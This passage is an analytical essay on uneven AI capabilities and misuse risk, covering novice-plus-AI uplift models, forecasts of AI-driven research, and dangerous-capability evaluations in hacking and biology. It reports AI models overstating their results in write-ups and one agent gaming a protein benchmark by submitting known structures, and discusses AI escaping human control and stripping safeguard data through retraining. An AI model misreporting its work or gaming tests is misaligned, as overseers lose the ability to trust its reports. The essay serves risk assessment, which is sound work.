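Although the two AI systems have the same average ability, the even one is about 18 times as likely as the uneven one to complete the project without help. When each works with a novice, the uneven one succeeds more than twice as often as the even one. If this is at all typical, unevenness lowers the risk from AI acting alone and raises the risk from people who use it.

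A second AI system would probably be a worse partner than the novice, because it would mostly duplicate the first system's strengths. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities in several systems and found that the systems differed in level but had broadly similar strengths and weaknesses. Language, social cognition and stored factual knowledge were among the strongest abilities in every system. Planning actions, working out how to use things as means to an end, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight were among the weakest.

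As in the risk chain, the hardest step is the main limit. If the novice's chance at step 5 drops from 0.5 to 0.05, making the step as hard for the novice as for the AI, the pair's chance of success falls from 38% to about 4%. Montague describes a project of this kind in claiming that, for new biological agents, one stage is vastly harder than the rest and AI barely eases it. The novice's chance of succeeding without the AI also falls, to 0.16%, so the AI still multiplies it by about 24. An assessment that gave only this multiple would describe both projects in the same way, although the pair is about ten times as likely to complete the original one.

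A hard step is less of an obstacle if the attacker can keep trying. Twenty independent attempts with a 5% chance each give a 64% chance of at least one success. But the attacker has to be able to recognise a success, and each failure must do little to set them back. Coey says more generally that best-case performance matters most where one success is enough, and gives the example of scientific problems whose solutions are easy to check. Someone trying to break into a computer can often see at once whether an attempt has worked. In a laboratory, one attempt may take weeks, and it may be hard to tell why it failed.

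Real projects may also be harder to divide than this one. Coey notes that some jobs are too messy to split into separate tasks, so one person or AI has to do the whole bundle. If the same partner had to do steps 3 and 4, the novice would be the better choice, with an 18% chance of completing both, and the pair's overall chance would drop from 38% to about 8%. Much practical work is hard to divide in this way because the person holding the equipment has to notice and correct problems as they happen.

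### When the user can't recognise bad advice

The 38% success rate also depends on the novice knowing when to follow the AI. A novice who followed it at every step would succeed only 0.4% of the time, which is worse than with no AI at all. One who flipped a coin at each step to choose between the AI's judgment and their own would succeed about 4% of the time. That is still two and a half times the chance without AI, but far below 38%.

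Good advice is difficult to tell from bad because the errors look plausible. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes them as local and opaque, meaning that a system may answer one question correctly and then give a confident, wrong answer to another that looks much the same. It cites a field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that appeared similar. Those consultants were professionals doing familiar work, and a novice has less knowledge with which to judge advice. In one case from a 2025 laboratory trial, people failed to recognise bad advice. Morris and colleagues add that users who have seen a system do something brilliant may overestimate its other abilities.

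Specialists are better able to catch mistakes, but they gain less. If a specialist's chances at the five steps are 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, the uneven AI raises their overall chance from 66% to 72%, while it raises the novice's from 1.6% to 38%. The theoretical gain is therefore largest for the people least able to achieve it, so I expect the real gain for amateurs to be well below the calculated one.

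This protection could weaken in two ways. A novice who can't judge an answer can still sometimes test it, for example by checking whether a program runs. The novice also may not have to decide which tasks to give the AI. Coey suggests that an AI could divide up the work itself and give a person the tasks that the person would do better. To do this, the system would have to identify its own weaknesses, so an assessor should test that ability too.

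### Weak points, the floor and substitutes

Morris and colleagues think a highly uneven system arguably poses less risk of escaping human control than one with even abilities, because it may lack the breadth to carry out a complicated plan in several fields without people to fill its gaps. *asking some of the right questions*, a LessWrong post about what would change its author's estimate of the risk from superintelligence, also lists more uneven capabilities as a reason for less worry. Both claims are about AI acting on its own. In the five-step project, the AI's gaps would stop it from succeeding alone, but they don't stop a malicious user who can fill them.

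As the capability floor rises, the AI depends less on that user. In this example, if the uneven AI's chances at its two worst steps rise to 0.5 each, its chance of succeeding alone goes from 0.4% to 21%, about 50 times as high. The pair's chance of success doesn't change, because the novice was already at least that good at both steps.

Long plans depend especially on the floor, the level of a system's weakest skills. A system that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes a 20-step plan about 12% of the time, while one that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes it about 82% of the time. Morris and colleagues note that catastrophic projects, such as planning a biological attack, rarely require only one narrow skill. They therefore want assessors to track the floor as well as the peaks, and they regard a rising floor as an early warning that dangerous peaks may follow.

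A task may suddenly become feasible for AI when a single weak point is fixed. *The Shape of AI*, an essay on bottlenecks, borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a weak point that holds back a whole system. In its main example, slide presentations, AI could already summarise a source but made dull slides until Google released a much better image generator, and then the whole task became feasible almost at once. The essay also describes a team that used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 medical reviews in two days, work that would traditionally take about 12 years of human labour. A person still had to handle a few cases because the AI couldn't email researchers for unpublished data.

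Who benefits first when an AI's weak point is fixed matters for a misuse assessment. If developers fix only step 5, raising the AI's chance of success there from 0.05 to 0.95, the AI alone succeeds 8% of the time, but the novice and the AI together succeed 72% of the time. The AI alone reaches 72% only once developers also raise its chance at step 4 to 0.9. The pair becomes dangerous one repair earlier because the user can cover the AI's remaining weakness.

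This analysis assumes the five steps a person would follow, but an AI might not need to follow them. The first chess programs to beat the world champion were very probably worse than leading grandmasters at judging positions, but they won because they could search through vastly more moves. If the uneven AI found another route to the same end that needed only the first three abilities in the table, it would succeed 85% of the time on its own. Coey expects people to build new sequences of tasks around what AI does well, for ordinary economic reasons, and criminals have the same incentive. So a finding that AI can't do some part of a job the human way is weak evidence that it can't get the job done.

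An AI system's strength in one area can't always make up for a weakness in another. Some programs for the board game Go played far above the best humans but had a blind spot that amateur players learned to exploit. A strength may compensate for a weakness until someone looks for the weakness, as defenders do.

### The Golem problem

In Jewish folklore, a golem is a clay servant that carries out orders with great strength but no understanding. Morris and colleagues use "Golem Problem" to describe a system with superhuman ability in a narrow field that lacks the common sense to use it safely. The system might pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the consequences, which they think could lead to accidents and misuse.

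Mowshowitz's review of GPT-6.2 Astra similarly describes a model with very high intelligence and very low wisdom. Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles badly to work out what the user wanted, and it tends to do more than they asked. But its judgment is also uneven. On one set of professional tasks that Mowshowitz cites, Astra did far better than earlier models on alignment, partly because it asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data.

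Poor judgement in an AI system can help people misuse it, as well as inconveniencing honest users. Recognising a malicious request is itself an ability, and a system may be weak at it even when its other abilities are strong. Coey writes that skill at explaining bioweapons is dangerous in a system that is bad at "evaluating moral intent". Morris and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that is strong at cyberattacks but easy to talk out of its rules. AI companies' safety policies mostly set thresholds for dangerous abilities field by field, and an assessor should also ask whether the system's judgement has kept up with its skill in each field.

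In *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, Chawla, Singh and colleagues expect harm from AI incompetence, such as false information, to decline as models improve, but harm from deliberate exploitation to persist or grow. They had six AI models rate 609 tasks in computer occupations for the risk and benefit of using AI with an expert in charge, and human experts checked a subset. Most of the models named malicious use as a concern for 12% of the low-risk tasks, 77% of the medium-risk tasks and all of the high-risk tasks.

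These ratings are AI models' opinions about risk at one moment, so they don't show whether either kind of harm is rising or falling. The reasoning is still plausible, because a more reliable model wastes less time for fraudsters as well as for honest users.

### One dangerous ability or several

Unevenness can make a system more or less dangerous, depending partly on whether a catastrophe requires several abilities or just one. Suppose there are four abilities, each with a danger threshold of 100. One system scores 80 on all four, while another scores 110 on the first and 70 on the rest, so both average 80. If any single ability above the threshold is enough for a catastrophe, only the uneven system is dangerous. If both systems then improve by 25 points on every ability, and a catastrophe requires all four, only the even system is dangerous, because the uneven one still scores 95 on three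 of them.

Commenters on *asking some of the right questions* disagree about whether uneven ability makes AI more or less dangerous. One argues that AI needs only one sufficient superhuman ability, such as hacking or persuasion, to threaten human survival, and that uneven progress would probably bring it sooner. Another doubts that anyone knows. People may wrongly believe an ability is essential to posing a threat, and a low score on it would then make them complacent. Or AI may be bad at something that is essential but that nobody has thought to measure, in which case the danger is smaller than it looks.

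Cryptography is the clearest case where one ability might be enough. *You Won't Have Access to the AI Frontier for Much Longer*, an essay from November 2026, compares a method for breaking codes with the atomic bomb. Soviet spies obtained details of the American design, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to build a bomb. A mathematical breakthrough can be used almost immediately by anyone who knows it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that in early December, after recent advances in cryptography, US security agencies and eight large companies, including Google and Microsoft, urged a rapid move to encryption that could withstand quantum computers. He also warns that AI will gain abilities that nobody had listed.

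Most other catastrophes seem to require several things at once. A biological attack requires knowledge, materials, laboratory work and a way to release the agent, and strength in one can't fully make up for weakness in another. But there are usually several routes to serious harm, and an attacker needs to complete only one. If ten independent routes each had a 4% chance of success, an attacker who tried them all would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

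The comparison changes again when a person works with the system. Suppose a catastrophe requires all four abilities, and an ordinary person has three of them but lacks the specialist one. The uneven system's score of 110 on that ability is enough to supply what the person is missing, while the even system's 80 is not. A system that is very strong in the right ability can therefore be dangerous in misuse whether a catastrophe requires one ability or several, and its weaknesses reduce the risk only if the user can't make up for them.

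### How long unevenness will last

Uneven ability would matter only briefly if AI were about to become good at everything. In an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, gives several reasons to expect the unevenness to last. She accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things and could be very disruptive soon.

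Her first reason is that some work is much easier to check than other work. Developers can train systems intensively on problems where a computer can mark the answers, which is why AI has improved so quickly at mathematics and coding. Nobody can mark a business strategy until years later. This difference matters for misuse because an attempt to break into a test computer also either works or fails. I therefore expect AI systems to remain better at hacking than at tasks such as running a secret organisation.

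Some work also depends on information that is hard to put into a form AI can read. A program is already text, but a colleague of Toner's manages grants through several awkward university systems with partly outdated instructions, and has to know whom to phone when they don't work. Ability may also be uneven because military systems face opponents who want them to fail, unlike a scientist's tools. Physical work is another source of unevenness. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds and rebuilds parts for experiments, and she doubts that AI without decades of such tinkering could match an experienced scientist's advice, even over a video call. If she is right, the people who do the physical work in a biological plot will remain hard to replace for some time, and the plotters may also find AI's practical advice disappointing.

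The main reply is that AI will soon automate AI research and can then fix its own weaknesses. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, also thinks automated research could soon produce billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything. On this view, AI will need a human partner only for a short time.

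There is good evidence that the acceleration has begun. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz describes an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic withheld the detailed bottleneck analysis from the public version.

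Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that faster research would not make AI good at everything, because systems become good at what they can practise and most work gives them nothing to practise on. The internet holds an enormous amount of code, but for most other jobs it holds only descriptions and advice. In Reed's view, human or AI researchers confined to a data centre couldn't simulate the missing experience, because they couldn't check the simulation against reality. They would improve their test scores and mistake this for skill. Reed proposes "Toner's Law": unevenness will last longer than we expect, even after we allow for the law itself.

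Reed's argument is strongest for skills that depend on other people's reactions, such as winning an election. It is weaker for skills that a company can test on its own computers, which include many of those useful for cyberattacks. Patel partly agrees about the missing experience. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he has long argued that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He and Reed disagree about how soon research could give models these abilities.

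AI's contribution to research has been uneven so far. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed without help at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing the software that serves models to users. In October, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These results are consistent with either view, because progress is very fast but the gaps haven't closed.

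Individual weaknesses can disappear quickly. On the visual puzzles in Morris and colleagues' example, the best score rose from 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 75% for Gemini 3 Pro and 98.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra. But new weaknesses become visible as the old ones go. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a review of Anthropic's strongest public model in November 2026, found that the remaining gaps were in taste and judgement, not simple errors. When asked for an original research paper, the model chose a clever question but wrote 182 pages, because it answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. A malicious amateur might find such gaps harder to notice than the plain mistakes of earlier models, and therefore harder to fill.

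Forecasters disagree about when an "intelligence explosion" might yield AI more competent than any human expert. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance of this happening before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Even Kokotajlo's estimate leaves time for someone to misuse an uneven system before that happens.

Toner wants people to start building defensive uses of AI now, such as protecting computer networks and detecting outbreaks. If AI were going to improve evenly, governments could wait for it to become good at these tasks. But if progress stays uneven, its defensive abilities may lag behind the ones that attackers use.

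## Tests of AI systems working alone

Developers and governments usually measure dangerous abilities by giving an AI system a task, some tools and a budget, and scoring what it produces without human help. They can repeat these tests cheaply on each new model, so the results tend to be the most recent evidence of systems' strengths and weaknesses. In late 2026, systems are strongest in mathematics, hacking and written knowledge of biology. They are much worse at choosing the next experiment, judging research and handling objects.

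### Mathematics and hacking

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the top level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best systems score too close to full marks to be ranked by it. The problems are at research level, so the natural human comparison is with specialists. Most adults would score about zero.

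Few crimes other than code-breaking require research mathematics. But the result fits Toner's point that AI improves quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answers, and hacking is one of those tasks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks hacking ability with a "time horizon". This is the length of the tasks a system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase each year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). They succeeded at almost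 all of the longest tasks, even though AISI limited them to 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Without the limit, they would have failed too rarely for AISI to calculate a reliable horizon.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. Three of them show how quickly the results changed in 2026:

| Range | What the model has to do | Successful runs |
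|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Complete a seven-step attack on an industrial control system | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Take over the research systems of a well-defended company network with no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

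Human experts would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Zero Energy is much harder. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that experts spent five months designing, building and securing it, and that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

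Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median run of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI gave the models only a goal. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had seen none of this in its earlier ranges. The model's twelve successes in twelve attempts also suggest that it is reliable at this task. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time.

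The test made the attack easier in some ways. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a set-up error started the models further inside the network than AISI had intended, though without login credentials. No security staff were watching, some standard protections were off, and the network was small and had no cloud services. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

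*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A bigger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the model could each improve the results. Misuse usually involves a person steering the model, and AISI didn't measure that.

AISI also tested versions without the safeguards in the public products. Those safeguards protect people only while developers keep control of the best models. AISI thinks open-weight models with comparable ability may appear in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

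Tests on real software weaken the objection that the ranges are artificial. The security company XBOW had ten experts examine Mythos Preview, and The Decoder reports that the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra discovered several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices, which GPT-5.6 Sol had not found. OpenAI says that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in multiple well-protected systems without a person directing each step, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

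### Biological knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments and how to fix it. SecureBio, a non-profit, developed it to measure practical knowledge that is hard to get from a textbook. About three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, nearly three times the expert average, in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It scored about the same on a newer version of the test whose answers are harder to guess by a shortcut. SecureBio excluded questions the model refused to answer, so the score measures the model's knowledge, not what an ordinary customer could get from it.

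That was only about three percentage points better than GPT-6 Astra. The new model also improved modestly on a test about human pathogens, but did worse on tests of molecular biology and of highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biological ability. Progress therefore looks much slower in biology than in hacking over the same few months, although both Astra models already scored far above the experts on these tests.

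### Coding agents and specialised biology tools

Biologists also use specialised AI tools, such as programs that design proteins. Until recently, it was reasonable to worry mainly about experts misusing these tools, because using one took skill and building one took much more. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents weaken this reasoning. An agent can run such a tool for someone who lacks the skill, and can help an expert try far more designs. It may also be able to modify a tool or build a new one.

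*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), from AISI and SecureBio, tested whether agents could build these tools. Each agent got training data and either a scientific paper or just its abstract. It then had 12 hours on one graphics processor, without internet access, to produce a working version of the tool the paper described. The researchers compared the copy with the original, built by human scientists, on one main measure, so 100% means the copy matched the original's score.

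They chose three tools: ProteinMPNN, which proposes protein sequences that should fold into a given shape; RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures; and an unnamed commercial program that designs molecules. The table gives the average of three attempts with the full paper.

| Agent | Molecule designer | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
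| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6%, by copying |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T (open-weight) | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

The agents did very well on the two simpler tools, at an average cost of under $20 an attempt. With only the abstract, Claude Opus 5 still reached 101% on ProteinMPNN, while the original code reached 89% when the researchers ran it for the same 12 hours. However, a score above 100% means only that the agent optimised harder for the chosen measure, and the copy may be worse than the original in other ways.

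None of the agents clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent success came from submitting a list of known protein structures instead of a program that could create new ones. Claude Opus 5 reached about 60% in its best attempts, but almost all of its proteins lacked one of the two main structural elements of natural proteins. The original code scored zero after 12 hours, so the task may have been too large for the time allowed.

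The agents may also have remembered some of the code. The researchers found clear or suggestive signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, which has been public since 2022, but in only three of 24 at the commercial program, whose code is secret. The commercial program therefore provides better evidence of the agents' ability, though it was also the easiest of the three. SecureBio later ran the test on a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, which scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks. Given what GPT-5.6 Sol did, evaluators need to check how an agent got a high score.

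In an experiment by Righetti and colleagues, Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no experience in biology, used a coding agent to retrain an open-weight biology model on material that its developers had left out for safety reasons. This took one weekend and about $760, and the agent never refused. The retrained model did better on the new material, but its improvement on similar material that it hadn't seen was not statistically significant. The researchers consider the actual risk low because other public models already do better. But the experiment shows that leaving out data is a fragile safeguard once an agent can do the retraining.

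Collecting the data may be harder than writing the program, however. Righetti and colleagues estimate that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train, while the protein data it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades to collect. The agents in ReproBAIT received the data, but an attacker who needed unpublished data would still have to obtain it, even with a very good coding agent.

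Designs also need testing. In August 2026, a team of experts with a well-equipped laboratory used specialised models to generate thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, of which 16 (about 5%) worked, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*.

### Laboratory decisions

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026, a set of 100 routine tasks in which an agent interprets raw experimental data. Earlier tests relied on charts and images that scientists had selected for publication. OpenAI designed BioBasicsBench to reflect everyday work in biology, which involves interpreting failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, and deciding what to do about them. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that the models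 still fall short in some areas.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested how well agents choose the next step in laboratory work. The researchers took 20 cases from real laboratory records and gave the agents only what the scientists had known at the time. They graded the answers on 20 to 22 points drawn from what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with about 41% each. Grading against the laboratory's decisions is a little unfair to the agents, since another good scientist might also have chosen differently.

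The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint showed that they often had the relevant knowledge. This is a problem for a novice who relies on the agent, because the novice wouldn't know what hint to give. An experienced biologist might give it without noticing.

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra describes a more ambitious exercise (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). The company Sequitur Research asked the model to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and to plan how to check the results. The job amounted to several weeks of work. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples and recover from mistakes, and nobody guided it once it had started.

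The test is meant to measure how much of the work the model can do by itself, so there is no human score for comparison. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying. The simulation assumes an advanced, well-resourced facility, which makes it a better model of a state programme or a corrupt insider than of someone working in a garage. It also omits the unexpected problems that cause much of the difficulty of laboratory work, because simulated samples behave only as their programmers expected.

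### Which weak spots would limit an attacker

As in the five-step project, a weakness in the AI limits only attackers who can't make up for it themselves. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compares the route to harm to a ladder on which a state or an expert starts with many rungs in place and a novice starts with few.

AI systems' weakness at inventing new AI methods would stop hardly anyone from misusing them, because a criminal can use an existing system without inventing a better one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether models could come up with a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, and even they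 didn't fully solve the task. The result matters more for predicting how soon AI might improve itself.

The same experiment revealed a more relevant flaw in the models, which overstated their results in their write-ups. Someone who relies on an agent for work they don't understand may believe such a report, especially in biology, where it can take weeks to find out that a step failed.

Poor judgement of plans could cause similar trouble. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) introduced the test of AI safety proposals on which GPT-6.2 Astra later did worse than chance. In August, the best model agreed with the experts on 60% of 92 pairs of proposals, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would score at least 60% about 4% of the time. Two other newer models scored near chance in Wang's rerun, so there is no sign of improvement.

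TASTE is about research proposals, and its findings may have little bearing on criminal plans. But if the weakness is general, it would matter most in laboratory work, where an attacker gets few attempts and learns little from each.

GPT-6.2 Astra also seems to be poor at inventing new biological threats. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for such ideas using a version without safeguards, and they reported that it struggled to combine known concepts creatively. This is mildly reassuring about the worst agents, but the weakness wouldn't hinder an attacker who was content with a known agent. The experts also used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge, so the exercise doesn't show what a determined specialist could get from the model.

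AI systems are still unreliable at physical work. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested general-purpose models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reported 96% success for a real humanoid that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines. Most adults could do that kind of job after a little practice. A robot with a 96% chance of getting each action right would complete 50 independent actions in a row only about 13% of the time, unless it could notice and correct its errors.

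Poor robotics would stop an AI acting alone much sooner than it would stop a malicious user, who can do physical work by hand. But laboratory work also requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing, which both the AI and an untrained user lack. A trained biologist already has this skill, so the AI's lack of it would matter little.

In biology, the systems are weak at practical steps that amateurs can't easily do themselves, which should limit amateurs considerably and experts very little. In hacking, by contrast, the tests reveal few technical steps that the best systems can't do. An attacker still has to get past the safeguards, gain a first foothold in the target's network and avoid its security staff.

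### What these tests can and cannot establish

A success is much more informative than a failure. If a model breaks into a network once, it can do so under those conditions, even if it fails on every later attempt. The exceptions are false successes, such as copied structures or remembered code, so researchers need to read what the model did as well as its score.

A failure may mean only that the testers prompted the model badly, allowed too little time or stopped too soon. Suppose a model can complete a certain attack one time in five. It has about an 11% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, and a tester who stopped there might conclude that it couldn't complete the attack. An attacker who made 100 attempts would expect about 20 successes. Refusals can also hide what a model is able to do. Muthupandiyan and colleagues had to leave Claude Fable 5 out of ReproBAIT because it refused, so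 their results don't show whether it could have built the tools.

Testers reduce this problem through elicitation, which means trying hard to get the model's best performance. They remove its refusals, give it good tools and plenty of computing time, and experiment with prompts. If the model still fails, that is reasonable evidence that it lacks the ability, at least for now. LabBench shows how much this effort can matter, since one extra sentence changed what the agents could do.

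Even if a model's success on a test is genuine, an untrained person may not be able to use the ability. On the Virology Capabilities Test, biology novices with AI scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times, while models working alone scored 55% to 61%. Presumably many of the novices asked the wrong questions or overruled good answers. A test of the model alone can't measure the effect of such mistakes, but they matter less when an agent does the whole job. In Zero Energy, the instructions consisted of a goal, so a user would have had little opportunity to interfere.

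The tests also cannot show whether real targets resemble the simulated ones. AISI acknowledges that its ranges have lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms. A model whose activity is easy to detect can get a perfect score in such a range but be caught within minutes in a bank's network. The next version of Zero Energy will have stronger isolation, and AISI will test models separately from outside the network and from inside it. This should at least show whether GPT-6.2 Astra needed its accidental head start.

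### When a system passes the test

Assessors often use a test to rule out a danger. They argue that if a system fails at a task easier than an attack, it can't carry out the attack. Once the system passes the test, that argument no longer applies, and the result doesn't show whether the system can carry out the attack.

A saturated test, on which systems score near the maximum, can hide large differences in ability. In a simple model that psychologists use for human tests, a system of ability a answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a − d)). On 100 questions of difficulty 0, a system with an ability of 4 gets about 98 right and one with an ability of 8 gets almost 100. A couple of badly written questions would be enough to hide that difference, and someone who had only the test scores might think the two systems were equally safe. But on a task of difficulty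 6, the first system succeeds 12% of the time and the second 88%.

A test can stop being reassuring well before any model gets full marks. The best models still miss almost 40% of the questions on the Virology Capabilities Test, so the test can still rank them. But they outscored expert virologists long ago, so nobody can now use it to argue that they know less about troubleshooting than a virologist does. A higher score, or a slightly lower one, would do little to change the level of concern.

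Harder tests are the obvious remedy, but each takes a lot of work to build and may soon be too easy. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the first Astra model that tried it passed. Biology tests are also limited because the most realistic ones would involve dangerous work that nobody should do. Once a system passes the tests that are safe to run, assessors can seek reassurance by measuring what people achieve with it or by showing that an obstacle outside the system, such as access to materials, would still stop an attacker. If neither reassures them, they have to rely on the safeguards.

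## Experiments comparing people with and without AI

Uplift trials compare people with and without AI, so unlike tests of AI alone, they include users' mistakes. They are slow and expensive, so there are few, and most used models that are now more than a year old. In biology, AI has helped untrained people a great deal with work on a computer. It helped them much less in the largest laboratory trial, though a later analysis suggests this was partly because the models of the time gave bad advice.

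### How an uplift trial works

Most trials recruit novices and randomly assign them to groups, so the groups differ only by chance. The control group should have everything an attacker without AI would have, which normally means internet access.

Researchers also have to decide in advance what counts as success. Finishing the whole job is the most relevant measure, but they learn little from a trial in which hardly anyone finishes, so they often record partial progress as well.

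Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend also testing the AI alone. Let H be how well people do without AI, AI how well the system does by itself, and HAI how well people do with it. The uplift ratio is U = HAI/H, and the synergy ratio is S = HAI/max(H, AI). If novices score 10%, the AI scores 60%, and novices with the AI score 40%, then U is 4 because the AI quadrupled the novices' score. S is only 0.67 because they would have scored higher by submitting the AI's answers unchanged.

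If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that AI has given people a new ability. In a small trial, everyone without AI could also fail through bad luck, since ten people who each have a 10% chance of success have a 35% chance of all failing. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want much larger trials, with at least a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold uplift. They also object to treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, because a small trial can easily miss a real effect.

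The early trials were about planning. In 2024, the think tank RAND had small teams plan a biological attack on paper, and found no significant difference between the plans made with and without AI. The same year, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies used models far weaker than today's, and producing a working weapon takes much more than a written plan.

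### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest laboratory trial so far, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial recruited 153 people from the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half were from biological fields. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

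The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and scientific papers. They could read discussion forums but not post on them, and firewalls blocked AI tools. The 77 people in the AI group could use the same sources, plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before learning which group they were in.

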